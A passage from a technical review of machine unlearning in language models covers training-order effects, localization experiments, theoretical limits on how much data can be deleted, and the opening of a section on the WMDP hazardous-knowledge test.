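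Ko and colleagues tried three times to repair another model by adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again with a gradient ascent method. The share of adjacent questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, even though 100 of the 161 questions were in the retain set every time. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on the questions instead restored its answers but also brought back harmful answers.

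Damage can also depend on what else is in the prompt. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports that unlearned models can do well on ordinary questions about retained subjects but become unreliable when a harmless question mentions something close to the removed subject. An example would be a question about hospital hygiene that cites a paper on a dangerous virus. A test that keeps the retained and forgotten subjects strictly apart would miss this problem.

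### Does it help to know where knowledge is stored?

One way to limit the damage might be to find the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and change only those. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on this approach by showing that editing weights in a different place from where existing methods located a fact could still change it. But those methods may have located the fact incorrectly, so a fair test needs a model in which researchers know where the knowledge is stored.

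Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, made such models from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using TOFU's invented authors as the data. They first trained all of a model's weights on the authors to be retained. They then trained it on the authors to be forgotten, but changed only a random 10% of its "value vectors", groups of weights that many researchers think store facts. Anything the model knew about those authors beyond what it could already guess therefore came from changes to that 10%. Finally, they ran four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, on either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

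Choosing the wrong place instead of the right one made no detectable difference. The main score is the area under a curve of retained knowledge against forgetting, where higher is better. Averaged over five runs, the scores for the two choices never differed by more than 0.007, and for NPO on Llama the wrong place scored slightly higher (0.625 against 0.619). To rule out a fault in the unlearning methods, Lee and colleagues also trained each layer to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never learned about the forgotten authors. The wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones, apparently because a network has many ways to cancel out what a few of its weights contribute.

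However, these scores measure a model's output, and a canceled fact may still be in the weights. To test for this in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They split the details into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept, and training on each group could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Their measure of precision is the chance that a weight holding details to be forgotten shows more sign of unlearning than a weight that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

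| Method, email addresses, 1B model | Precision | Answer still reproduced | Change on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 0 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | −6 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | −18 points |
| Given the true location | 0.915 | 1.6% | +2 points |

AlphaEdit and MemFlex are supposed to target the relevant parts of a network, yet they scored exactly at chance. This is harsher than it should be. Both choose whole components, and the planted details were scattered evenly over individual weights, so no choice of components could have scored much better. (The ARC-Easy changes all come in steps of two points, which suggests a sample of only about 50 questions.)

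The last row shows gradient ascent with a retain loss, applied only to the correct weights. Boglioni and colleagues then trained all the unlearned models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times for each forgotten person. The restricted method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licenses.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust. But they did not test the same method on an equally large set of wrong weights, the comparison on which Lee and colleagues based their conclusion. The restricted method also used a different loss from SimNPO and changed far fewer weights, and either difference could explain part of its advantage. The location of the changed weights may have little effect on a model's outputs but more on whether the knowledge returns. That would reconcile the two studies,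 but neither group tested both effects.

These results also bear on the biology experiment, where SGTM gathered biology into a few weights as well as separating its representations. Lee and colleagues' result makes it less likely that location alone explains the fourfold saving, but Shilov and colleagues' gradients suggest another explanation. If biology text pushes mainly on the biology subnetwork, gradient ascent on that text will mostly change that subnetwork, even if no one specifies which weights to update, and the weights that hold chemistry and history will change less. That would still count as less entanglement in the broad sense, since the subjects share fewer weights. But the separation of representations that Wybitul and colleagues measured in the last layer would then be partly a sign of what protects the other subjects rather than the protection itself.

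## The same training data in a different order

Wybitul and colleagues trained models on the same articles in different ways, which made unlearning harder for some models than others. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, changed only the order of the data. They proved that two copies of a simple kind of model, trained on the same data in different orders, diverge under the same gradient ascent, so they can't both match a single retrained model. They then found similar divergence in language models.

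Order matters in practice because developers train language models in stages. After pretraining a model on general text, they usually train it further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and reason in steps. Someone who downloads the finished model may not know the order of these stages, and local unlearning methods don't use that history anyway.

### An example with one weight

Training order changes the result even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, stage A moves it halfway from its current value to 1, and stage B moves it halfway from its current value to −1. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while training on B and then A takes it to −0.5 and then to 0.25.

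If someone now asks for B to be deleted, retraining on A alone gives 0.5 regardless of the original training order. Gradient ascent on B pushes the weight away from −1. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies both the distance from −1 and the gap between the two models by 1.1.

| Steps of gradient ascent | B learned last | B learned first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
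| 2 | −0.09 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 1.44 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 87.0 | 145.7 | 58.7 |

The model that learned B first gets close to 0.5 after two steps, but the other model needs seven, so no single number of steps works for both. After 50 steps, the gap between the models is about 117 times as wide as it was at the start, and both are far from 0.5.

### The theorem and its proof

Yu and colleagues proved the general result for overparameterized linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and has more weights than training examples. Many different settings of the weights then fit the data equally well, so the order of training can influence which one the model ends up with. Let θ be the list of weights, X the features of a stage's examples and y the correct answers. Each stage minimizes

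‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²,

where θ_prev is the list of weights from the previous stage and μ sets how strongly training holds the model near them. (The example above has μ = 1.) One model trains on A and then B, and the other on B and then A.

Both models then go through gradient ascent on k forget examples, with features X_U and answers y_U. With step size η, each step is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ(X_U θ_{t−1} − y_U).

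Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y_U. The difference Δθ_t between their weights after t steps is therefore

Δθ_t = (I + M_U)^t Δθ_0, with M_U = (2η/k) · X_UᵀX_U,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of weights unchanged.

The rest of the proof splits the initial difference Δθ_0 into a part that lies along the forget examples and a part at right angles to all of them. M_U has no effect on the part at right angles, so that part stays the same forever. Along the forget examples there are k independent directions, and each step multiplies the difference in each one by a factor greater than 1. For a single forget example of length one and a step size of 0.05, the factor is 1.1, as in the table. Yu and colleagues show that if the data come from continuous random distributions, the part along the forget examples is almost certainly not zero, and a test set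 of at least k examples will detect it. Once t is large enough, the average squared difference d between the two models' predictions satisfies

d ≥ c · (1 + ρ)^(2t),

where c and ρ are positive constants that depend on the initial difference, the forget set and, for c, the test set. If both models were within a squared distance ε of the same retrained model, d could be at most 4ε. When d passes that limit, at least one of them has missed the target.

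Gradient ascent on the forget set cannot change a linear model's weights in directions at right angles to all of that set's inputs. If two models trained on the same data in different orders differ in those directions, they cannot both reach the retrained model's weights, even with the best stopping time for each.

The exponential growth is of limited significance because gradient ascent on a squared error also multiplies each model's error on the forget examples, so either model alone would eventually diverge from any fixed target. Developers would stop long before that, and the bound may not apply to the first few steps. The rate is also specific to squared error. In the simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, a model's distance from its starting point grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so two models can't separate exponentially.

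The theorem also assumes that both models have the same target. This holds when the forget set is an entire stage, as in the example. If the forget set is only part of a stage, retraining in the original order gives each model a different target. The distance between the targets is fixed, while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. At least one model therefore still ends up far from its own target, though this may take longer.

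### Four orders of fine-tuning

To see whether order matters within a realistic number of steps, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The training had four stages: following instructions (4,000 examples), facts about TOFU's invented authors (4,000), grade-school mathematics from the GSM8K collection (8,000) and refusals of harmful requests (4,500). The refusals were the forget set and came first, second, third or last, depending on the version, while the other stages stayed in the order given here. Retraining without the refusals would therefore take all four versions through the same three stages in the same order.

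Each of the 20 fine-tuned models then went through one pass of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. The forget score is the average fall in the log-probability of the standard refusal and 20 rewordings of it. A score of 1 means the probability dropped to about 37% of its earlier value. The table shows the scores for gradient ascent. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest change in GSM8K accuracy across the four orders.

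| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last | Spread in GSM8K change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 | 47 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 | 12 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 24 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 | 57 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 | 28 points |

The spread in GSM8K changes exceeds 20 points for four of the five models. Yu and colleagues describe these changes as accuracy losses, but the scores for Llama 2 13B are positive for all four orders, on a scale where higher is better. The size of the spread is therefore clearer than whether accuracy rose or fell. The two largest models have low forget scores partly because the researchers used half the learning rate for them.

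Some of the differences in side effects arise because one model had forgotten more than another when unlearning stopped. But order also mattered when models had forgotten similar amounts. Llama 3.1 8B had a forget score of 7.2 when the refusals came second and 8.2 when they came third, yet the average log-probability of the correct answers about TOFU's authors changed by 1.1 in one case and 3.1 in the other.

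### Slower forgetting of recent training

Unlearning was usually slowest when the models had learned the refusals last. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect and report one exception, Qwen2.5 1.5B with SimNPO. Their scores show another, Qwen2.5 14B with the same method, so 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method fit the pattern. In Qwen2.5 14B, gradient ascent even made the refusals more likely on average when they had been learned last. This may be because the score includes rewordings, which can become more likely when gradient ascent makes the original wording less likely.

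Yu and colleagues suspect that a model fits the data from its last training stage especially well. Gradient ascent would then start slowly, because the gradient is close to zero when the model gives an answer a probability near 1. But this can't be the whole explanation; in both Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, two versions with nearly identical initial predictions still diverged during unlearning. So a developer couldn't predict the outcome just by checking how likely the unwanted answers were before unlearning.

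Order also affected how broadly the model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 40 harmful requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded openings of a compliant answer. They tried all six orders of the three kinds of response, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the two compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, which were the only orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first, the alternative wording also became less likely. This is a tiny experiment on one model, but it suggests that the same procedure can suppress either a specific sentence or a broader behavior, depending on training order.

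### How strong the evidence is

The results could partly reflect chance. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers 75 times with different random seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier. For most methods, the results varied more between classifiers than between unlearning runs. The recursion in the theorem also covers this case, since it applies to any two models that start with different weights, whatever caused the difference.

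Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B with four seeds. The differences between training orders far exceeded the margin of error in the first few unlearning steps, but the margins widened as unlearning went on. They report no such repeats for the larger models. The divergence persisted with other learning rates and another learning-rate schedule, though at one high rate the model that forgot most slowly also had the worst side effects. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* reports that reordering the forget set during unlearning also changed the balance between forgetting and retention in image classifiers.

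A more serious gap is that Yu and colleagues did not train the model without refusals, although doing so would have taken only three stages of fine-tuning for each base model. Their experiments show that the unlearned models differ from one another, but not how far each is from the target or whether any of the four orders comes acceptably close.

### Why the retrained model is an ill-posed target

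A problem is ill-posed if the available information doesn't determine a single answer. In the one-weight example, training on B and then A left the weight at 0.25, and the right result after deleting B was 0.5. Suppose instead that A had come first and had trained the weight toward 3 rather than 1. The weight would have gone to 1.5 and then to 0.25, and the right result after deleting B would be 1.5. A local method would receive the same weight and the same forget example in both cases, so it couldn't return the right result in both.

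Yu and colleagues argue that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: using only gradients from the forget set, working without the model's training history, and reaching retrain equivalence. Their theorem proves less than this, because it covers only gradient ascent on a linear model. Their experiments cover two more methods. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) provide broader support in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. They prove that for some learning algorithms, the forget set and the trained model are not enough for unlearning unless the model has stored extra information about its data.

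Local unlearning can be useful even though its target is ill-posed, because a developer can test whether a model gives fewer harmful answers. But a method that produces a close match to a retrained model in one experiment may not do so with the same settings on a model with a different training history.

### Methods outside the theorem

The theorem does not rule out training designed for later deletion, methods that use retained data, or certified procedures, which come with a formal guarantee such as one based on the (ε, δ) definition. Each relies on something that the local methods lack.

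Retained data can counteract the growth of the gap. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) studies unlearning that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Near the original model, the matrix that replaces I + M_U is

J = I − η(1 − α)H_R + ηαH_F.

H_R and H_F describe how sharply the errors on the retain and forget sets curve as the weights change, and α sets the balance between them. If α is 1, this reduces to the matrix in the theorem. Otherwise, the retain term shrinks differences in the directions that matter for retained data, provided the steps are small. Where both sets depend on the same directions, the two terms oppose each other, so the retain term would help least with foundational knowledge.

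Training on retained data during unlearning can also fail to help. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a simple classifier whose forget and retain examples shared features. For some sizes of forget set, combining ascent on the forget examples with descent on the retain examples moved the classifier away from the retrained one, so leaving it unchanged would have been better.

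A developer who plans for deletion can record the information that local methods lack. In *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026) used the same kind of staged training as Yu and colleagues, with a pull toward the previous weights. Their method stores the change in the weights and an approximation of the curvature for each stage. To delete a stage, it uses these records to estimate how the stage's effects carried through later training, then subtracts those effects. It then adds random noise to cover the remaining error, which gives an (ε, δ) guarantee.

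Hu and colleagues tested the method on 30 successive image-recognition tasks. Before they added noise, the weights were 0.0087 away from those of the retrained model, compared with 0.0835 for a version that kept no records and relied on noise alone. Unlearning took 269 seconds, and retraining took 951. But they trained only a small classifier of about 420,000 weights on top of an existing network. The version with the smallest error also needed six times as much graphics memory as retraining, although a simpler approximation with nearly the same error needed only about 20% more.

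### From linear regression to neural networks

A trained neural network responds roughly linearly to gradient ascent while the changes to its weights are small, so the recursion describes the first steps fairly well. It becomes less reliable as the weights move further, because the curvature changes with them. Two networks trained in different orders may also have different curvature from the start, whereas M_U is the same for both linear models. The theorem therefore explains how a small difference can grow, but it can't predict how fast it will grow in Llama or Qwen.

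The order of training data leaves a mark on a language model's weights. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts in sequence. A simple classifier could then tell from the model's activations, with about 90% accuracy, whether the model had learned about a person in the first or the last stage. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, accuracy was still about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that an unlearning method might be able to recover part of a model's training history, though this classifier needed examples whose stage was already known.

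### Knowledge from pretraining

Yu and colleagues' training stages all came after pretraining, so applying their results to knowledge acquired during pretraining requires inference. Suppose a developer wants to remove biology from a model that was later trained on medical questions. That later training will have taught the model to use the biology it already had. A model pretrained without biology would have learned something different from the same questions, perhaps memorizing answers it couldn't connect to anything else. To match that model, unlearning would have to remove the biology and also change what the original model learned from the medical questions. Gradients on biology text show which weights affect the model's predictions of that text now, but not how later training would have changed the weights if the model had never learned biology. Retrain equivalence is therefore probably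 harder to reach for pretrained knowledge that later training built on than for facts added at the end.

In the image-and-text models discussed earlier, pretrained knowledge faded more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge, although the recency effect might suggest that the oldest knowledge should be the easiest to forget. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* suggests that invented facts added by fine-tuning are relatively isolated, so reversing the fine-tuning can undo them, while pretrained knowledge may be entangled with much else. Age could make pretrained knowledge easier to forget while entanglement makes it harder, and Yu and colleagues varied only age.

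Faster forgetting of older knowledge might also be mostly suppression. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned a set of grammatical rules and were then fine-tuned on data that lacked some of them. The missing rules soon became unlikely in the output, but the networks could still relearn most of them much faster than a new network could learn them. This advantage disappeared only after much longer fine-tuning. If large language models behave similarly, later training stages that leave out a subject could make knowledge of that subject easier to suppress while much of it remains in the weights.

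## Proofs about how much can be deleted

Yu and colleagues' theorem covers only gradient ascent on one simple kind of model. It doesn't establish whether a better method could match a retrained model, or how many training examples a developer can delete before accuracy suffers. Other theorists have answered these questions for simple models, and their answers depend mostly on what information the developer kept from training.

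### Deletion capacity

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) set up the framework that many later proofs use. Let A(D) be the model that training produces from the data D, and let s(D) be the side information, which is anything else the developer stores in case of later deletions. The unlearning procedure B receives the forget set F, the model and the side information. Its output, B(F, A(D), s(D)), must meet the (ε, δ) definition given earlier, except that it is compared with B(∅, A(R), s(R)), a retrained model after B has processed an empty request (∅). B can therefore add random noise in both cases, so the original training needs none.

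A procedure that always returned the same useless model would meet this definition, so Sekhari and colleagues also require accuracy. Excess error is a model's average loss on new data from the same source, minus the lowest average loss any setting of the weights could achieve. The deletion capacity is the largest number m of examples that can be deleted while keeping the expected excess error within a limit α, even if the worst possible examples are chosen.

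Which examples are deleted matters even when unlearning is exact. Suppose a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads from 100 flips, of which 50 were heads. Flips can be deleted exactly by subtracting them from the totals and recomputing the average. But if the 20 people who ask for deletion all recorded heads, the estimate falls to 30/80, or 0.375. Retraining on the remaining flips would give the same wrong answer. Sekhari and colleagues proved that for some problems, the number of examples that can be deleted without losing too much accuracy can't exceed a fixed fraction of the data, even if the unlearning algorithm can use all the remaining data.

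### Hiding every example in advance

Differential privacy makes it possible to delete examples without changing the model. A training algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far one record can move the weights and adding enough random noise to hide that effect. If the noise hides the combined effect of any m records, the model is already nearly indistinguishable from one trained without them, and the unlearning algorithm B can return it unchanged.

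The drawback is that the noise must hide every possible group of m records, because no one knows during training who will later ask for deletion. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, worked out how many deletions this approach allows. Up to a constant factor, the capacity is

m ≈ nεα / √(d · log(1/δ)),

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of weights, α is the permitted excess error, and ε and δ set how closely the result must match retraining. The logarithm is natural. More data, a looser guarantee or a higher tolerance for error allows more deletions. More weights allow fewer, because every weight needs noise.

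With a million training examples, ε = 1, α = 0.1, d = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the numerator is 100,000 and the denominator is √(10,000 × 13.8), or about 372. The capacity is therefore about 270 examples. The table shows the capacity for models with more weights.

| Weights (d) | Approximate capacity (m) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 270 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 |
| 100,000,000 | 2.7 |
| 7,000,000,000 | 0.3 |

Huang and Canonne proved that no method of this kind can do better. They started from a known limit on how accurately a private algorithm can estimate the averages of d yes-or-no attributes, and extended it to groups of records. They considered an algorithm that can hide any m of n records, and applied it to a dataset of n/m people in which each person's record appears m times. The algorithm hides all m copies of any person's record, so it is an ordinary private algorithm for n/m people, and the known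 limit applies to that smaller number. Hiding someone whose record appears 100 times is therefore as hard as hiding one person in a dataset a hundredth of the size.

(The proof of the limit needs δ to be well below 1/n, whereas in the example they are equal. With δ = 10⁻⁹, the answer would fall only to about 220.)

### Why the formula doesn't apply to language models

The last row of the table has as many weights as Llama 2 7B, but it doesn't show that deleting a single document from such a model is impossible, because Huang and Canonne assume a convex loss and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. A loss is convex if, at any point between two settings of the weights, it is never higher than the straight line between their losses. Huang and Canonne also assume that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning it can't change faster than a fixed rate as the weights move, and that the weights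 stay within a bounded region. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola, √α replaces α in the formula and 270 becomes about 850.

Even for convex losses, the guarantee of successful deletion requires differentially private training, so it doesn't cover a model trained without the added noise. The limit on how much can be deleted is proved for at least one convex loss, and other losses may allow more.

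Huang and Canonne also present their limit as covering every method without side information, but their proof covers only algorithms that are differentially private for m changes, which don't use the forget set. In the coin example, by contrast, the model is the average, so anyone who knows the deleted flips and the total number of flips can remove them exactly. Gradient ascent and NPO also use the forget set, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

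### What stored information buys

Sekhari and colleagues' own method uses both the forget set and side information. It stores the Hessian, a table of d × d numbers that describes how the training loss curves around the final weights w. When a request arrives, it subtracts the forget set's contribution from the Hessian to get H, the average curvature on the n − m retained examples. It then computes

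w_new = w + (1/(n − m)) · H⁻¹ · (sum of the gradients on F) + noise.

The method doesn't need the retained examples themselves. At the end of training, the gradients on all the data sum to zero, so the sum over the retained examples is the exact opposite of the sum over the forget set. The update is therefore a single step of gradient ascent on the forget set, rescaled by the curvature of the retained data. Ordinary gradient ascent lacks that rescaling, so its step size in each direction isn't adjusted for curvature.

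For losses that are strongly convex and whose curvature changes smoothly, the distance between the weights after the step and the retrained weights is at most proportional to (m/n)². The noise only has to mask this error, whereas the noise in differential privacy has to mask the whole effect of the deleted examples. The capacity therefore falls with the fourth root of d instead of its square root.

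A developer who stores all the data can do better still. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, proved that the lowest excess error any procedure can guarantee is, up to a factor that depends on the loss,

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The first term is the ordinary error from having a limited sample, and the second is the error added by deletion. Retraining from scratch adds an error of (m/n)², so it is essentially the best option unless ε is larger than about d. With 10,000 weights, an ε that large would let probabilities differ by a factor of e^10,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Regehr and colleagues also found that allowing δ above zero gives no real advantage here, although it helps considerably in differential privacy.

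The next table applies the formulas from their comparison to the earlier example, without constants and logarithms. The value in the first row is lower than the 850 above because these formulas are for the stricter guarantee with δ = 0.

| Stored for later deletions | Cost of deletion | Capacity, d = 10,000 | Capacity, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (differential privacy) | (dm/εn)² | 32 | 0.3 |
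| Hessian | (m/n)² + (d/ε)² · (m/n)⁴ | 5,600 | 560 |
| All the data (retraining) | (m/n)² | 316,000 | 316,000 |

When all the data is stored, the number of weights no longer affects how much can be deleted. For this kind of model, the small capacities in Huang and Canonne's formula result from keeping no data and ignoring the forget set, and large models are not inherently harder to unlearn from. Storing the Hessian instead of the data would be impractical for a language model, because with 7 billion weights it would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up about 100 million terabytes at two bytes per entry.

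### When the model and the forget set are not enough

Most methods tested on language models store neither the data's curvature nor a record of training. Radić and colleagues studied the strictest case, forget-only unlearning, in which the procedure receives only the trained model and the forget set.

Ridge regression, one of the learning algorithms they analyze, shows the difficulty. Suppose it scores each topic by adding up the labels of its examples, each +1 or −1, and dividing by the number of examples plus one. A topic with one positive and one negative example scores 0, and so does a topic with three of each. Deleting one positive example should change the score to −1/2 for the first topic and −1/6 for the second. As in the one-weight example, the model and the request are the same in both cases, so a procedure can't give both correct answers unless it also receives the number of examples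 behind each score.

Radić and colleagues call this a shared-deletion example. In general it consists of N datasets that all contain the forget set F and meet two conditions:

- Training on any of the datasets gives the same model, or nearly the same.
- Retraining without F gives models that are at least a distance Δ apart.

They also require that the procedure barely change a model when there is nothing to delete, which rules out one that returns the same output for every request. Let u be the probability that, given an empty request, it moves a retrained model by more than r, where r is less than Δ/2. For datasets that give exactly the same trained model, and with closeness defined as in (ε, δ)-unlearning with δ = 0, their impossibility theorem becomes

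ε ≥ log N + log(1 − u)

and

ε ≥ log((N − 1)/N) − log u.

(Their full version uses Rényi divergence, a more flexible measure of how far apart two distributions are, and also covers datasets that give only similar models.)

The proof uses the fact that the procedure receives the same inputs whichever dataset was used, so its outputs have the same distribution too. The N correct models are more than 2r apart, so regions of radius r around them don't overlap. For at least one dataset, the output therefore lands in the region around its correct model with probability at most 1/N. A retrained model would land there with probability at least 1 − u. Comparing these two probabilities gives the first bound, and comparing the probabilities of missing the region gives the second.

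With two datasets and u = 0.01, the unlearned model misses the correct region at least half the time for one of them, while a retrained model misses it at most 1% of the time. These probabilities differ by a factor of at least 50, so ε must be at least 3.9. With 1,000 datasets, the first bound gives a factor of 990. If the trained models are similar but not identical, the difference may help the procedure find the correct region, and the bound weakens accordingly.

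Other common algorithms have the same problem. The lists −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 both have a median of 0. Deleting two zeros from each changes the medians to −10 and 10, the two ends of the range. For hard-margin support vector machines, which separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap, deleting a single example can make the distance between the correct answers arbitrarily large. Therefore, no useful forget-only procedure can satisfy any fixed ε on every dataset.

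### Repetition and hidden information

Another of their proofs bears directly on knowledge that appears often in the training data. Suppose that τ labeled examples are always enough to single out one rule among those a classifier could learn. Let the forget set contain τ + 1 copies of the examples that single out rule A, and let the retained data be the τ or fewer examples that single out rule B. A classifier that minimizes its total mistakes will learn rule A, because rule A gets at most τ examples wrong, while every other rule gets at least one wrong in each copy, or at least τ + 1 in total. After the forget set is deleted, the correct rule is B, but the trained classifier would have been the same if the retained data had singled out rule C.

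The repeated examples mask what the model would have learned from the other data. This masking is probably weaker in language models, because they learn probabilities and can retain traces of minority views. Still, if a forget set dominates what a model learned about a subject, a developer may be unable to tell from the model what it would have learned without that set.

Radić and colleagues also calculated how much a model would have to store to avoid this problem. One of their learners labels every number from its smallest positive training example upward as positive. If the positive examples are 3, 4 and 9, it stores only the 3. Deleting the 3 should move the boundary to 4, but if the examples had been 3, 8 and 9, the boundary should move to 8, so the stored 3 is not enough to find the new boundary. For 1,000 examples drawn from a range of 1,024,000 values, they constructed a case in which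 the boundary carries 10 bits of information about the data. Supporting deletions of up to 100 examples takes about 1,000 bits, minus an allowance for errors.

A similar requirement applies to side information. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) includes a proof that uses a dataset in which each item appears either once or twice. When someone deletes one copy of an item, the correct model depends on whether another copy remains. The developer therefore has to store side information in proportion to the number of possible items, even though each request deletes only one copy.

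Radić and colleagues' impossibility theorem has to depend on the learning algorithm because a learner can avoid the impossibility by storing its entire dataset inside the model. The unlearning procedure can then read the data, remove the forget set and retrain. Storing the data this way weakens privacy, since anyone who obtains the model also obtains the data. Huang and Canonne avoided side information for the same reason.

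Language models memorize some of their training text, but no one has shown that an unlearning procedure could use that memorized text in this way, and Radić and colleagues leave the question open. Their theorem shows that a general guarantee for forget-only methods needs some further condition, such as a model that responds stably to deletions, a good substitute for the missing data, or a weaker goal than matching a retrained model. They have not applied their bounds to modern language models, and the theorem doesn't prove that gradient ascent must fail on Llama.

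### What certified methods achieve

The proof behind a certified method is about the procedure, so an outsider can't use it to confirm from the weights that a company followed that procedure. For convex losses, several certified methods need less computation than full retraining, but the reduction can be modest. Regehr and colleagues found an error in the accuracy analysis of one method, which continues training from the original model on the retained data. Under the corrected analysis, the method is about as accurate as retraining and faster only by a logarithmic factor.

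Guarantees for neural networks usually depend on adding noise. In *Leveraging Per-Example Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) obtained guarantees that don't require a convex loss and that vary with how hard each example is to unlearn. Their theory covers Langevin dynamics, a form of training that adds random noise at every step. For ordinary fine-tuning, they have only experimental evidence that the same patterns hold. Hu and colleagues' certificate covers only a small classifier.

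Guarantees can also weaken with repeated deletions. Huang and Canonne proved that if a procedure leaves the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete and uses no side information, then k successive requests, each with a guarantee of ε, have a combined guarantee of kε. Ten requests at ε = 0.5 would allow probabilities to differ by a factor of e⁵, about 148. A developer who removed a subject one document at a time could have very little assurance about the subject as a whole.

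### Documents are not facts

All these bounds are expressed in numbers of training examples. As with the Montreal travel guide, a certificate that one document has been unlearned doesn't guarantee that the model has lost a fact that thousands of other documents state or imply. The theory assumes the forget set is already specified and provides no method for finding those other documents.

If a fact appeared in 10,000 of a million documents, removing it would exceed the capacity of both lower-compute methods in the comparison above, even with only 10,000 weights, though retraining could still do it. These capacities assume that someone picks the most damaging examples to delete. That may seem too pessimistic for ordinary privacy requests from unrelated people, but it is more realistic for removing a fact, because the deleted documents all support the same conclusion.

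The hard case that Regehr and colleagues used to establish their limit is the closest the proofs come to deleting knowledge. Almost all the examples are zeros, and the remaining few share a single nonzero value, the signal. The request deletes every example that carries the signal, so the retained data are the same whatever the signal was. An unlearned model that stays close to a retrained one can't reproduce the signal accurately, so it has a high error on new data, where the signal still appears.

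Excess error includes mistakes about the deleted subject as well as mistakes about everything else. When the goal is to remove knowledge, mistakes about the deleted subject are the intended result. A model that had lost only its knowledge of hazardous biology would still score badly on data that included hazardous biology. A limit on the removal of knowledge would have to count only the mistakes about other subjects, and none of these theorems separates the two.

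## Hazardous knowledge in the WMDP test

Developers can't prove mathematically that a large language model has lost all knowledge of a subject, so those who want to remove dangerous biological knowledge have to rely on tests. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in March 2024 together with RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. RMU lowered scores on these questions nearly to the level of guessing. Other researchers have since retrained unlearned models and examined their neurons to find out whether the knowledge was gone.

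### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

A public test can't contain real instructions for making weapons, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that is a prerequisite for the dangerous material, closely related to it, or a component of it. They describe three levels of knowledge: ordinary textbook science, expert knowledge with both good and bad uses, and the most hazardous information. WMDP tests the middle level. The researchers hope that removing this expert knowledge from a model will also remove the most hazardous information, while preserving as much textbook science as possible.

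Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Li and colleagues first released 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and later reduced the set to 3,668. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because a model may know the individual facts without being able to combine them into a plan. Li and colleagues checked whether the questions are a reasonable proxy by also testing an unlearned model on a private set of more hazardous biology questions, and its score fell on those as well.

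### The scores first reported for RMU

RMU's forget set for biology contained research papers that the question writers had drawn on, and its forget set for cybersecurity contained documents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set was general encyclopedia text. The WMDP questions were not used in training. The table shows scores before and after unlearning, in percent except for MT-Bench.

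| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
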